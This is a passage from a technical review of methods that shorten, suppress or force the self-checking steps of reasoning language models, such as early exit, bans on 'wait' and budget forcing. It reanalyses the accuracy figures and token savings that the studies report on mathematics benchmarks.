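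Another test of the same general idea went much worse. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that stopping traces on the basis of a single confidence reading gave an accuracy of 0.44 on four sets of competition problems, compared with 0.55 for full traces. It recommends stopping only when the answer and the confidence have been stable over several steps. Both studies used MATH-500 and AIME 2024, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The result may depend on where in the trace the software takes its reading.

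Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, check at fixed intervals and use a stricter measure than DEER's. Every 1,000 tokens, their software prompts the model for a final answer, which the model writes by always choosing its most probable token. Certainty is the lowest probability of any token in that answer. If the model gives the three digits of 408 the probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90, DEER's measure is 0.96, which is enough to stop. The certainty is only 0.90, so the model would continue under any of the thresholds that Nogueira and colleagues tested (0.96 to 0.99). They chose the lowest probability because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

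They ran each model 64 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, saved the traces, and then worked out where the rule would have stopped each one. This is a cleaner design than DEER's, because the text up to the stopping point is identical with and without the rule.

| Model and threshold | Average change in problems solved, out of 30 | Runs that solved fewer | Runs that solved more |
|---|---|---|---|
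| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 0.96 | −0.92 | 39 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 0.99 | −0.34 | 25 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 0.99 | −0.29 | 18 | 0 |

At the stricter threshold, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, although the paper says that the method preserves it. The drop is too consistent across runs to be chance, so the removed text must have repaired slightly more answers than it broke. The drop is between the 0.4 points that Zhang and colleagues lost when they stopped traces with a probe and the 2.9 points that Kang and colleagues lost when they stopped at an early candidate answer. The method also reduced token use only slightly. For the 14-billion-parameter model at 0.99, the reduction was 1,063 tokens per problem, about 3% of the 32,000-token limit.

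### Blocking the words that open a check

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduce NoWait, a method that bans reflection words, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They built the list of banned words by running QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, splitting the traces at blank lines and picking out the most frequent words. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "verify" and "double-check", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". For each model, they listed every token containing one of these words and removed unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". During generation, software sets the scores of the tokens left on this list so low that the model almost never picks them.

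| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Each AIME figure covers 150 attempts, so a difference of two points is three answers. The ban did no clear harm to these models on these problems, but it lowered the accuracy of two models that answer questions about images on all four benchmarks. The worst case was Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on EMMA-mini, where accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5% and the traces shrank by 60%.

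Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned from a larger model's output, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models depend on the structure of the traces they learned from, and that without reflection words they fail to check their work on hard problems. These losses contradict the abstract's claim that NoWait does not compromise the models' usefulness. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which presents a competing method, warns that a complete ban on reflection words can disrupt reasoning. Its method treats them as a cue to assess whether the reasoning so far is sufficient.

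Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to be more selective by targeting reflections that merely affirm earlier work, which was usually already correct. They used a language model to find such passages in 500 solutions to MATH problems, and its labels were 80.6% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. The first word of an affirming passage tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. They therefore block "wait" only where the reasoning model gives it a probability below a threshold.

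With a threshold chosen separately for each of five models, this saved 8.4% to 18.7% of the tokens and changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. But the average covers four benchmarks of very different difficulty. At a threshold of 0.9, which blocks all but the most probable uses of "wait", the mean change across the five models was:

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0 |
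| AMC 2023 | −0.3 |
| MATH500 | −0.4 |
| AIME 2024 | −2.9 |

All five models lost accuracy on AIME 2024, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Any one of these losses could be due to chance, but together they suggest that some of the blocked reflections helped on hard problems.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, penalized "thinking tokens" such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but" heavily enough to prevent them entirely. They tested one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on six sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on OlympiadBench and 1.8 on AMC, and fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points on MATH500, Minerva, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The paper reports 30.6% fewer tokens and an average gain of 0.1 points, but the average change across its six printed scores is a loss of 0.6 points.

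Results outside mathematics are mixed. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a prompt to discourage reflection words. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 28.0% to 33.1%. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts rose from 64.5% to 81.3%. The benefit was less consistent on mathematics, and the paper notes that suppression may sometimes remove useful deliberation. NoWait, by contrast, slightly lowered accuracy on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

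### Does unchanged accuracy mean that the checks were idle?

When accuracy holds after such a cut, it is tempting to conclude that the checks had been doing nothing. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The intervention removed the checks.
2. It did nothing else that could have raised accuracy.
3. There were enough errors for good checks to repair.
4. If the checks had been repairing errors, accuracy would have fallen without them.

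Banning a word doesn't necessarily remove the check it would have introduced. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B under NoWait still rejected a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. When Liu and colleagues had a model continue several times from the same point in a trace, one continuation began "Wait, let me double-check", another "Let me double-check", and a third "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". Blocking "wait" would leave the other two openings available. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model that hardly ever writes "wait", but they note that a model can reflect without using the word. Suppression therefore shows at most that a model can do without certain words. Early exit is a better test in this respect, because it removes everything after the stopping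 point.

Cutting a trace also helps the model finish within its token limit, which can raise accuracy even if the removed checks were useful. Ding and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the unmodified model's answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,410, so many must have reached the limit. They report that the penalty reduced failures due to excessive reflection or truncation from 86% to 37%, apparently as a share of all wrong answers. Since overall accuracy barely changed, other kinds of wrong answers must have become much more common. Either most of the answers that now fit within the limit were still wrong, or the penalty caused about as many errors as it fixed.

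DEER's results show signs of the same effect. With full traces, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly worse than guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model finds the right answer at its first step, then keeps verifying and never gives a final answer. DEER improved accuracy more when the token limit was tighter. With the full DeepSeek-R1 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, DEER caused one additional error on AIME and one on MATH.

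How much a check can repair depends on how many errors there are, and a rule that stops only confident models cuts the traces with the fewest. Yang and colleagues give enough detail to show this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on the 500 MATH-500 problems. These counts follow from their percentages:

| | Traces | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER stopped the trace | 438 | 29 | 7% |
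| DEER never stopped the trace | 62 | 23 | 37% |

Even perfect checking could have repaired only 29 answers in the stopped traces. If the removed checks would have repaired 13% of those answers, the loss would be about four out of 500, well within the variation between two runs of the same model. The rule left checking in place in the other 62 traces, where errors were five times as common. DEER also stopped fewer traces on harder tasks.

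Certainty-Guided Reasoning separates right and wrong answers in a similar way. In one version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave no answer if its certainty stayed below 0.99. On average, its wrong answers fell from 7.8 to about 4.1 out of 30, while its right answers fell only from 22.2 to 21.4. Many of the wrong answers therefore had low certainty, and the model never exits early in those cases.

Removing useful checks could leave accuracy unchanged even when there are plenty of errors to repair. Suppose a model has 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones before its checks, and the checks repair 20 answers and break 20. Removing all the checks would leave accuracy at 85%, although they had been repairing 13% of the errors. Yang and colleagues compared answers one by one and found that DEER turned some wrong answers into right ones and a smaller number of right answers into wrong ones. Some of these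 changes may be random differences between runs, but the text that DEER removed may also have repaired some answers and broken others.

There is also direct evidence that models write "wait" in response to errors. Kou and colleagues gave a version of the open-weight model OLMo-3 partial solutions that were either correct or had one arithmetic error inserted. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences 73.7% of the time after an error and 25.4% of the time after correct steps. The test used artificial errors and did not measure whether the model went on to fix them. Still, the word was nearly three times as common after an error, so it is not just a habit of style. A complete ban suppresses it after errors as well as after correct steps.

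The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, on competition mathematics, the removed text adds little on balance to the accuracy of the larger open-weight models. Certainty-Guided Reasoning gives the best estimate for early exit, with about 2% to 4% more wrong answers at its strictest threshold. For suppression, the nearest equivalent is from *Self-Verification Dilemma*, where blocking every detected recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Neither estimate applies to image questions or to small models trained on another model's traces, where NoWait lowered accuracy much more.

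Nogueira and colleagues also tested a version that can lengthen a trace. If the model tries to end its reasoning while its certainty is below the threshold, the software replaces the end marker with "Wait", so the model has to continue. This is a form of budget forcing, which controls a trace's length by cutting it off or blocking its end. Early exit does not shorten these uncertain cases, where further checking should have the most errors to fix. But with the added reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model did about as well as without any intervention, the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse, and most of the token savings disappeared.

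## What happens when the model is made to continue

Muennighoff et al. (2025) introduced budget forcing with s1, a model they built to find a simple way of getting better answers from longer reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. They chose the questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, diversity and quality, and training on the whole pool worked hardly any better.

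The software lengthens a trace by replacing s1's end marker with "Wait" one or more times. It shortens a trace by inserting the end marker at a set length and prompting the model for its answer. Muennighoff et al. write that an extension can lead the model to double-check its answer, "often fixing incorrect reasoning steps". On AIME 2024, extensions raised s1's accuracy from 50% to 57%.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so s1 went from 15 right answers to 17. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined s1's published answers after each of seven extensions. Accuracy stayed roughly level at first, rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. It then fluctuated because s1 kept changing its answer to a single problem. Some answers also changed while accuracy was roughly level. Of two problems on which its answers varied, s1 solved only one after the first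 "Wait" and only the other after the second. A user would therefore not know how many extensions to ask for, and a researcher who picks the number with the best score has used the answer key to choose it.

With budget forcing, s1's accuracy also rises steadily with the length of its traces. Wu attributes most of this rise to the half of the method that cuts traces short, rather than to the half that extends them with "Wait". A limit of 500 tokens forces s1 to answer before it has finished working, and each higher limit, up to 8,000, lets it finish more problems. Two chat models with no training in long traces show the same pattern.

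### Three explanations for a gain

If a model gives more right answers after a forced "Wait", the word may have started a real check that found an error. The extra tokens may instead have helped regardless of their content, because the model does more computation when it writes more tokens. Or the model may have stopped before finishing its work, in which case almost any continuation would help.

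Replacing "Wait" with another word shows whether the word itself matters. Adding filler of the same length, such as a row of dots, shows whether more computation helps without any checking. Letting the model run without interruption shows whether the gain from continuing only makes up for stopping the model early. A fresh attempt with the same number of tokens shows whether continuing works better than starting over.

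### Other words, and a token trained for the purpose

In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) made three small models continue reasoning by inserting "Alternatively", "Hmm", "Wait", or the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again", and compared the results. The models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the software forced up to three continuations within a limit of 9,216 tokens.

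They also trained a new token to do the same job. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The new token's embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait", and reinforcement learning adjusted it while the rest of the model stayed fixed. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and in the required format. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

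| Model and questions | No forcing | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Critique instruction | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
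| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 35.7 | 41.3 |

Making the models continue with "Hmm" gave accuracy within one point of "Wait" on all five question sets and all three models. Explicitly requesting a critique hardly helped anywhere and lowered the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K by two points. If forced continuation worked by telling the model to check, the explicit request should have helped most. The request may have failed because models seldom write instructions to themselves in a trace.

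The wording did matter, though, because "Alternatively" raised accuracy much less than "Wait" on the easier questions. The learned token raised it most, by 15.4 points for the Llama model on GSM8K. One embedding can hardly add arithmetic ability to a model, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model first calculated an egg farmer's weekly earnings as $7,938. After the learned token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the right answer, $294.

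That example looks like a real correction, but the average results could have other explanations. The learned token consistently produced the longest traces, so its advantage may come partly from extra computation or from finishing work that the model would have left undone. Ringel and colleagues found that the learned token also gave higher accuracy among answers of similar length, but this is weak evidence against the role of length because those answers may come from questions that differ in difficulty.

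The way researchers mark answers can reverse the result. A program first looked for each answer in the required format, and another language model judged the answers the program could not read. When only the program marked answers, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%. When the language model's judgments were included, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. Including them also reduced the learned token's gain from 14.8 points to 5.6, so most of its apparent improvement on these questions came from better formatting.

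Neither Wu nor Ringel and colleagues tested filler text. The closest case is in Wu's experiments, where the chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered a second "Wait" by copying its previous reply word for word 87% of the time, and its accuracy did not change. Extra tokens are evidently not enough to improve accuracy if the model uses them to copy, but this is only weak evidence about filler that leaves the computation free for other work.

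They also did not compare a forced continuation with a fresh attempt of the same length, or with a majority vote among several attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain in the table comes from returning to the old work and how much from having another try.

### Letting the model finish

In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) provide the clearest evidence that unfinished work can explain a gain from making a model continue. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on 525 long traces from the s1 project, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 GSM8K questions. The training gave higher rewards for shorter correct answers and penalized unfinished ones.

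To test the models, the researchers divided the reasoning into steps of at most 256 tokens and added "Wait" between steps. They also let each model answer without interruption. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 32 | 42 | 50 | 53 | 52 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on long traces | 32 | 43 | 54 | 62 | 62 | 67 |
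| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 43 | 58 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 65 |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy roughly doubles with "Wait", but this is not strong evidence that the word helps, because the model did better still when the researchers left it alone (last column). In the one-step test, 75% of its responses were incomplete, so much of the later gain must come from finishing them. The original model reached 58% accuracy with an average of 508 tokens when uninterrupted, but only 52% with 3,389 tokens in 16 steps.

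Reinforcement learning improved accuracy at every number of forced steps, by an average of 9.2 points over fine-tuning alone. That average excludes uninterrupted runs, in which the model with only fine-tuning was two points more accurate. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model briefer, reducing the tokens per uninterrupted answer from 5,158 to 669. Sixteen forced steps then raised its accuracy by two points but used four times as many tokens. This gain is the only sign in this experiment that continuing did more than recover accuracy lost to interruptions.

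### A model that training has made brief

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that stop early because of how developers train them. Developers usually limit the length of each attempt during reinforcement learning to reduce computing costs. An attempt that reaches the limit without an answer typically scores zero, so training discourages long reasoning even where it would have led to the right answer.

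The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, then tested it on AIME 2024 and 2025. It scored 34.8 points higher than the original model under the same limit, but 30.2 points lower when the limit was about 64,000 tokens. At the higher limit, the trained model still wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original wrote about 27,000 and kept improving as the limit rose. The researchers call this effect budget internalization. They also found it in two other small models, and all 18 of their training runs on mathematics showed the same reversal.

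If the trained model lost accuracy only because it stopped too early, forcing it to continue should restore much of that accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed its end marker and final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Its accuracy at the high limit did not change on AIME. It rose by 2.7 points on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and by 5.0 points on the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench.

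They conclude that the training had compressed the model's reasoning and not merely taught it to stop sooner. The AIME result supports this, but the test was mild. Even with the extensions, the traces were less than a third as long as those of the starting model, so the experiment shows that "Wait" could not restart long reasoning, but it does not show that longer reasoning would have been useless. Forcing the model to continue also helped more on programming than the overall conclusion suggests, recovering more than half of the trained model's 9.0-point gap with the starting model.

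How cut-off attempts are scored seems to be an important cause of the loss at high limits. When the researchers instead made the model give an answer at the limit during training, that loss largely disappeared, but so did most of the gain at low limits. Fine-tuning on traces that the researchers had cut short produced the same effect as reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on naturally short traces did not.

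### Answers repaired and answers lost

Accuracy can rise overall even when the model changes some right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, the learned token changed 7% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. Since 78.1% were right without the token, this gives a repair rate of about 32% of the wrong answers and a break rate of about 3% of the right ones. On AIME 2024, 9% of the answers changed in each direction, which gives a repair rate of 12% and a break rate of 38%.

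The AIME rates probably exaggerate the token's effect. In another setting, with up to two continuations and a slightly lower token limit, only 1% and 2% of the answers changed. The rates in the other settings may come from comparing traces that the model generated separately, which often disagree on hard problems anyway. The GSM8K figures hardly varied between settings, so they are more reliable.

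Wu also ran four other models repeatedly on AIME 2024. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of right answers.

| Model | Attempts | Right at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 90 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 70% |
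| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 99% |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the only reasoning model of the four, started with 70 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It changed one answer after the first "Wait" and still had 70 right, so it must have replaced one wrong answer with another. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed 27 answers for a net gain of one. Wu tried to make the replies less repetitive by raising the temperature, which makes the models choose unlikely tokens more often. The models repeated themselves less, but accuracy fell for the three chat models, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct started with no right answers.

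Wu departed from s1's method by adding "Wait" after the complete response and sending the whole conversation back to the model, so the test is closer to a review of a finished answer than to an extended trace.

Outside mathematics, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted a single "wait" to make eight open-weight models continue reasoning. This often added 100 to 200 tokens, and 55 of the 64 average quality scores fell. The scores are not independent, because they come from four automatic measures of the same translations at two token limits, but the overall decline is clear. The researchers conclude that a model's stopping point is a meaningful signal that it has reasoned enough for the task.

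In the same study, most of the mid-sized models did improve their finished translations when they revised them in a separate pass, provided that they could reason for 500 to 1,000 tokens first. However, the models had written the original translations without reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning itself rather than from correcting a draft.

### When continuing helps

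The best evidence for forced continuation comes from cases where the model has not finished its work, as in the 256-token steps on GSM8K. But in that setting, letting the model run until it stops by itself is simpler, and it gave both the original and fine-tuned models higher accuracy than any number of forced steps.

Low certainty is another plausible reason to make a model continue, but the direct evidence so far is disappointing. Certainty-Guided Reasoning forced the model to continue only when its certainty was low, and accuracy did not improve.

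The effect of a forced "Wait" also seems to depend on how much the model already reconsiders unprompted. It greatly reduced the blind spot Tsui describes in models without reasoning training, and in Wu's runs the chat models changed 14% to 30% of their answers after it, compared with 1% for the reasoning model. Yet Ringel and colleagues' three models, all trained on a reasoning model's traces, still gained on GSM8K. On AIME, where their traces were already long, only the Llama model improved clearly. The length and content of the trace may therefore predict the effect better than the type of model does. A model trained to reason at length can still answer an easy question without reconsidering, and a forced "Wait" then makes it reconsider, as it would have done unprompted on a harder question.

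## How reconsidering can lose a correct answer

A model can lose a correct answer by dropping a correct line of reasoning before it produces an answer, or by replacing a correct answer it has already produced. Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 begins "17 × 25 = 425, so subtract one 17", which leaves one step to reach 408. The first kind of loss occurs if the model instead writes "Alternatively, split 24 into 20 and 4", makes a slip and ends at 398. The second occurs if it finishes the subtraction, writes 408 and later changes it to 398. The break rate counts only the second kind, because a line dropped early never produces a candidate answer.

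### Leaving a correct line too early

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for abandoning a promising line of reasoning before working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME problems, the hardest MATH500 problems and GPQA-Diamond. They collected phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these phrases in each response and decide which marked a real change. They call each stretch of text between real changes a "thought".

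On AIME 2024, wrong responses had on average about 5.2 times as many switches between thoughts as right ones (418% more) and about 3.3 times as many tokens (225% more). The models therefore switched about 1.6 times as often per token in wrong responses. They also switched more on the harder levels of MATH500, so some of the difference is probably because the problems they got wrong were harder.

A model that switches approaches often may find a good one and abandon it, or it may not understand the problem and try one bad approach after another. To tell which, Wang and colleagues gave each thought to two judge models, along with the problem and its correct answer. The judges rated how confident they were that they could solve the problem from that thought, and a thought counted as correct if either judge gave the top rating. By this standard, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least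 one correct thought.

The researchers tested the judges on the final thoughts of 90 responses to AIME problems. The judges accepted 82.9% of the thoughts that led to right answers and rejected 81.8% of those that led to wrong ones. That is not accurate enough to support the 70% figure, because a response with many thoughts gives the judges many chances to accept a bad one. If they wrongly accept 18.2% of bad thoughts, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they accept at least one of n bad thoughts is

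1 − 0.818ⁿ

This comes to 70% for a response with six bad thoughts and over 99% for one with 25, as in the paper's main example. Mistakes about the same response are probably not independent, which would lower these figures, but the judges' mistakes could still account for much of the 70% even if few of the wrong responses contained a correct thought.

"Correct" is also used loosely here. The judges were capable reasoning models that had the answer, so they may have been able to complete a line of reasoning that the original model could not.

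The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

score = average over wrong responses of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ total tokens)

In the main example, QwQ-32B-Preview's first thought is that two given equations look like ellipses, which is a workable start. That thought ends after 411 tokens. The model then generates 24 more thoughts and ends with a guess after 7,681 tokens in total, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946. A response with no correct thought scores 0, because the model apparently did not understand the problem.

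Average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, with no consistent relation to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score on AIME 2024 (0.37) and the highest on the hardest MATH500 problems (0.65). But it got only eight AIME problems wrong, so its average there comes from eight responses. The score also depends heavily on the judges, since it will be close to 1 if they accept even one bad thought near the start of a long response.

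### Making the model stay with a line

A better test of underthinking is to discourage switching and see whether accuracy rises. Wang and colleagues did this with a penalty on words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. The penalty subtracts 3 from each such word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, which divides the word's odds by e³, or about 20. They chose these settings using AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. The table gives averages over 32 attempts at each problem, without and with the penalty.

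| Model and questions | Accuracy (%) | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, although the smallest gains could be due to chance. QwQ-32B-Preview's 5.8-point gain on AIME is more convincing. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, from 62.7% to 74.0%, so the penalty seems to have helped with problems it otherwise hardly ever solved.

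However, larger drops in switching did not bring larger gains in accuracy. The largest gain came with the smallest drop, 14%, while a 65% drop on GPQA-Diamond brought only 1.5 points. If abandoned lines of reasoning were the main cause of wrong answers, we would expect the largest gains where switching fell most. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea. It hardly reduced switching, and accuracy fell to 72.4%.

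The penalty applies to every switch, including those away from a bad idea. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent only the harmful switches. When the model writes a phrase such as "Alternatively", the software sends the preceding thought to a process reward model, a model trained to score individual steps of reasoning. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch and inserts a sentence that calls the idea promising and tells the model to explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem. Because the score comes from a second model, this is external feedback and not intrinsic self-correction.

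The reported gains are large. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025, for example, rose from 30.0% to 53.3%. But a test of other thresholds on AIME 2024 casts doubt on these gains. The table gives each model's accuracy without the intervention, in percent, and the change at each threshold, in percentage points.

| Model | No intervention | Change at 0.68 | Change at 0.69 | Change at 0.70 | Change at 0.71 |
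|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | −2.2 | −12.2 | +11.2 | −12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | −3.0 | +0.3 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | −9.3 | −9.3 | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | −6.2 | −6.2 | +7.2 | −6.2 |

All five models do well at a threshold of 0.70. At 0.71, three of them do 6 to 12 points worse than with no intervention. Changing the threshold by 0.01 should affect only the few thoughts whose scores lie in between, so it is hard to see how it could cause such a large drop. Every accuracy with the intervention also equals a whole number of problems out of 30 (the smallest model's 40.0% at 0.70 is exactly 12). That would be unlikely if the figures were averages of 32 attempts, as the paper states, and it suggests they come from single runs. The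 SmartSwitch gains are therefore weak evidence that models leave good ideas too early.

Two of the paper's comparisons are more useful. In the first, at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the software encouraged the 1.5-billion-parameter model to continue with whatever it was doing. The model scored 18.9% on AIME 2025, against 20.0% with no intervention. In the second, Wang and colleagues' penalty raised the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 31.3%, a modest gain like those in their own paper.

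### Changes of plan in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked at reasoning shifts of any kind, whether or not the model had already reached an answer. They trained three models with reinforcement learning, saved copies at regular intervals, and collected over a million traces. Most came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which worked on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. The rest came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics. GPT-4o found shifts in 6.3% of all traces.

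The smallest model reached the right answer in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. The results are very different when the tasks are analyzed separately.

| Questions | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model changed its plan most often on Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. Even if changing plans had made no difference on any task, pooled accuracy would have been about 5% when the model changed its plan and 16% when it did not. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about four fifths of the observed gap in pooled accuracy.

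On crosswords, traces with a shift were twice as likely to be right as traces without one, but at the highest of the four temperatures they were 4.5 points less accurate.

On mathematics problems, traces with a shift were less accurate than those without one, partly because of differences in problem difficulty. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, before and after the regression that compares attempts at the same problem.

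| Model | All problems together | Same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −17.6 | −5.3 |

Differences between problems explain more than half of the gap for each model, and more than three quarters for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining 5 to 8 points could arise because shifts do harm, or because a model is more likely to change its plan when an attempt is already going badly.

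The accuracy gap between traces with and without a shift also depended on the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of the smallest model's mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without, and the effect was not significant in the regression. In the other four fifths, the gap was 22.9 points. The gap may be smaller for uncertain traces because more of them are wrong even without a shift.

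Shifts did not become helpful at any stage of training. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also searched for what they consider genuine "aha moments", in which a model that nearly always failed a problem at earlier stages, with few shifts, then does better on it in traces that contain a shift. On mathematics, at most 0.6% of the combinations of problem and training stage met these criteria at the thresholds they selected for the smallest model. With eight traces per combination, often only one or two might contain a shift, so the test could easily miss a real improvement or count a lucky result as one.

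The paper gives two conflicting shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics: 0.00–0.25% in the main text and 4.70–5.17% in the appendix table it cites. The higher range is more credible, because the appendix gives counts of 188 to 207 shifts per 4,000 traces and the main results table has a matching average of 4.96%. The main text calls R1's accuracy after a shift unstable because there were so few cases. But with about 200 cases at each temperature, the estimate is reasonably precise, and R1 was right in only 20.4% of traces with a shift, compared with 54.3% of those without. The prompt limited R1 to 750 tokens, however, so neither shift rate describes its normal behaviour.

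### A forced second pass

In their second-pass experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro triggered reconsideration by adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass repaired 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The table gives the repair and break rates calculated from the paper's counts.

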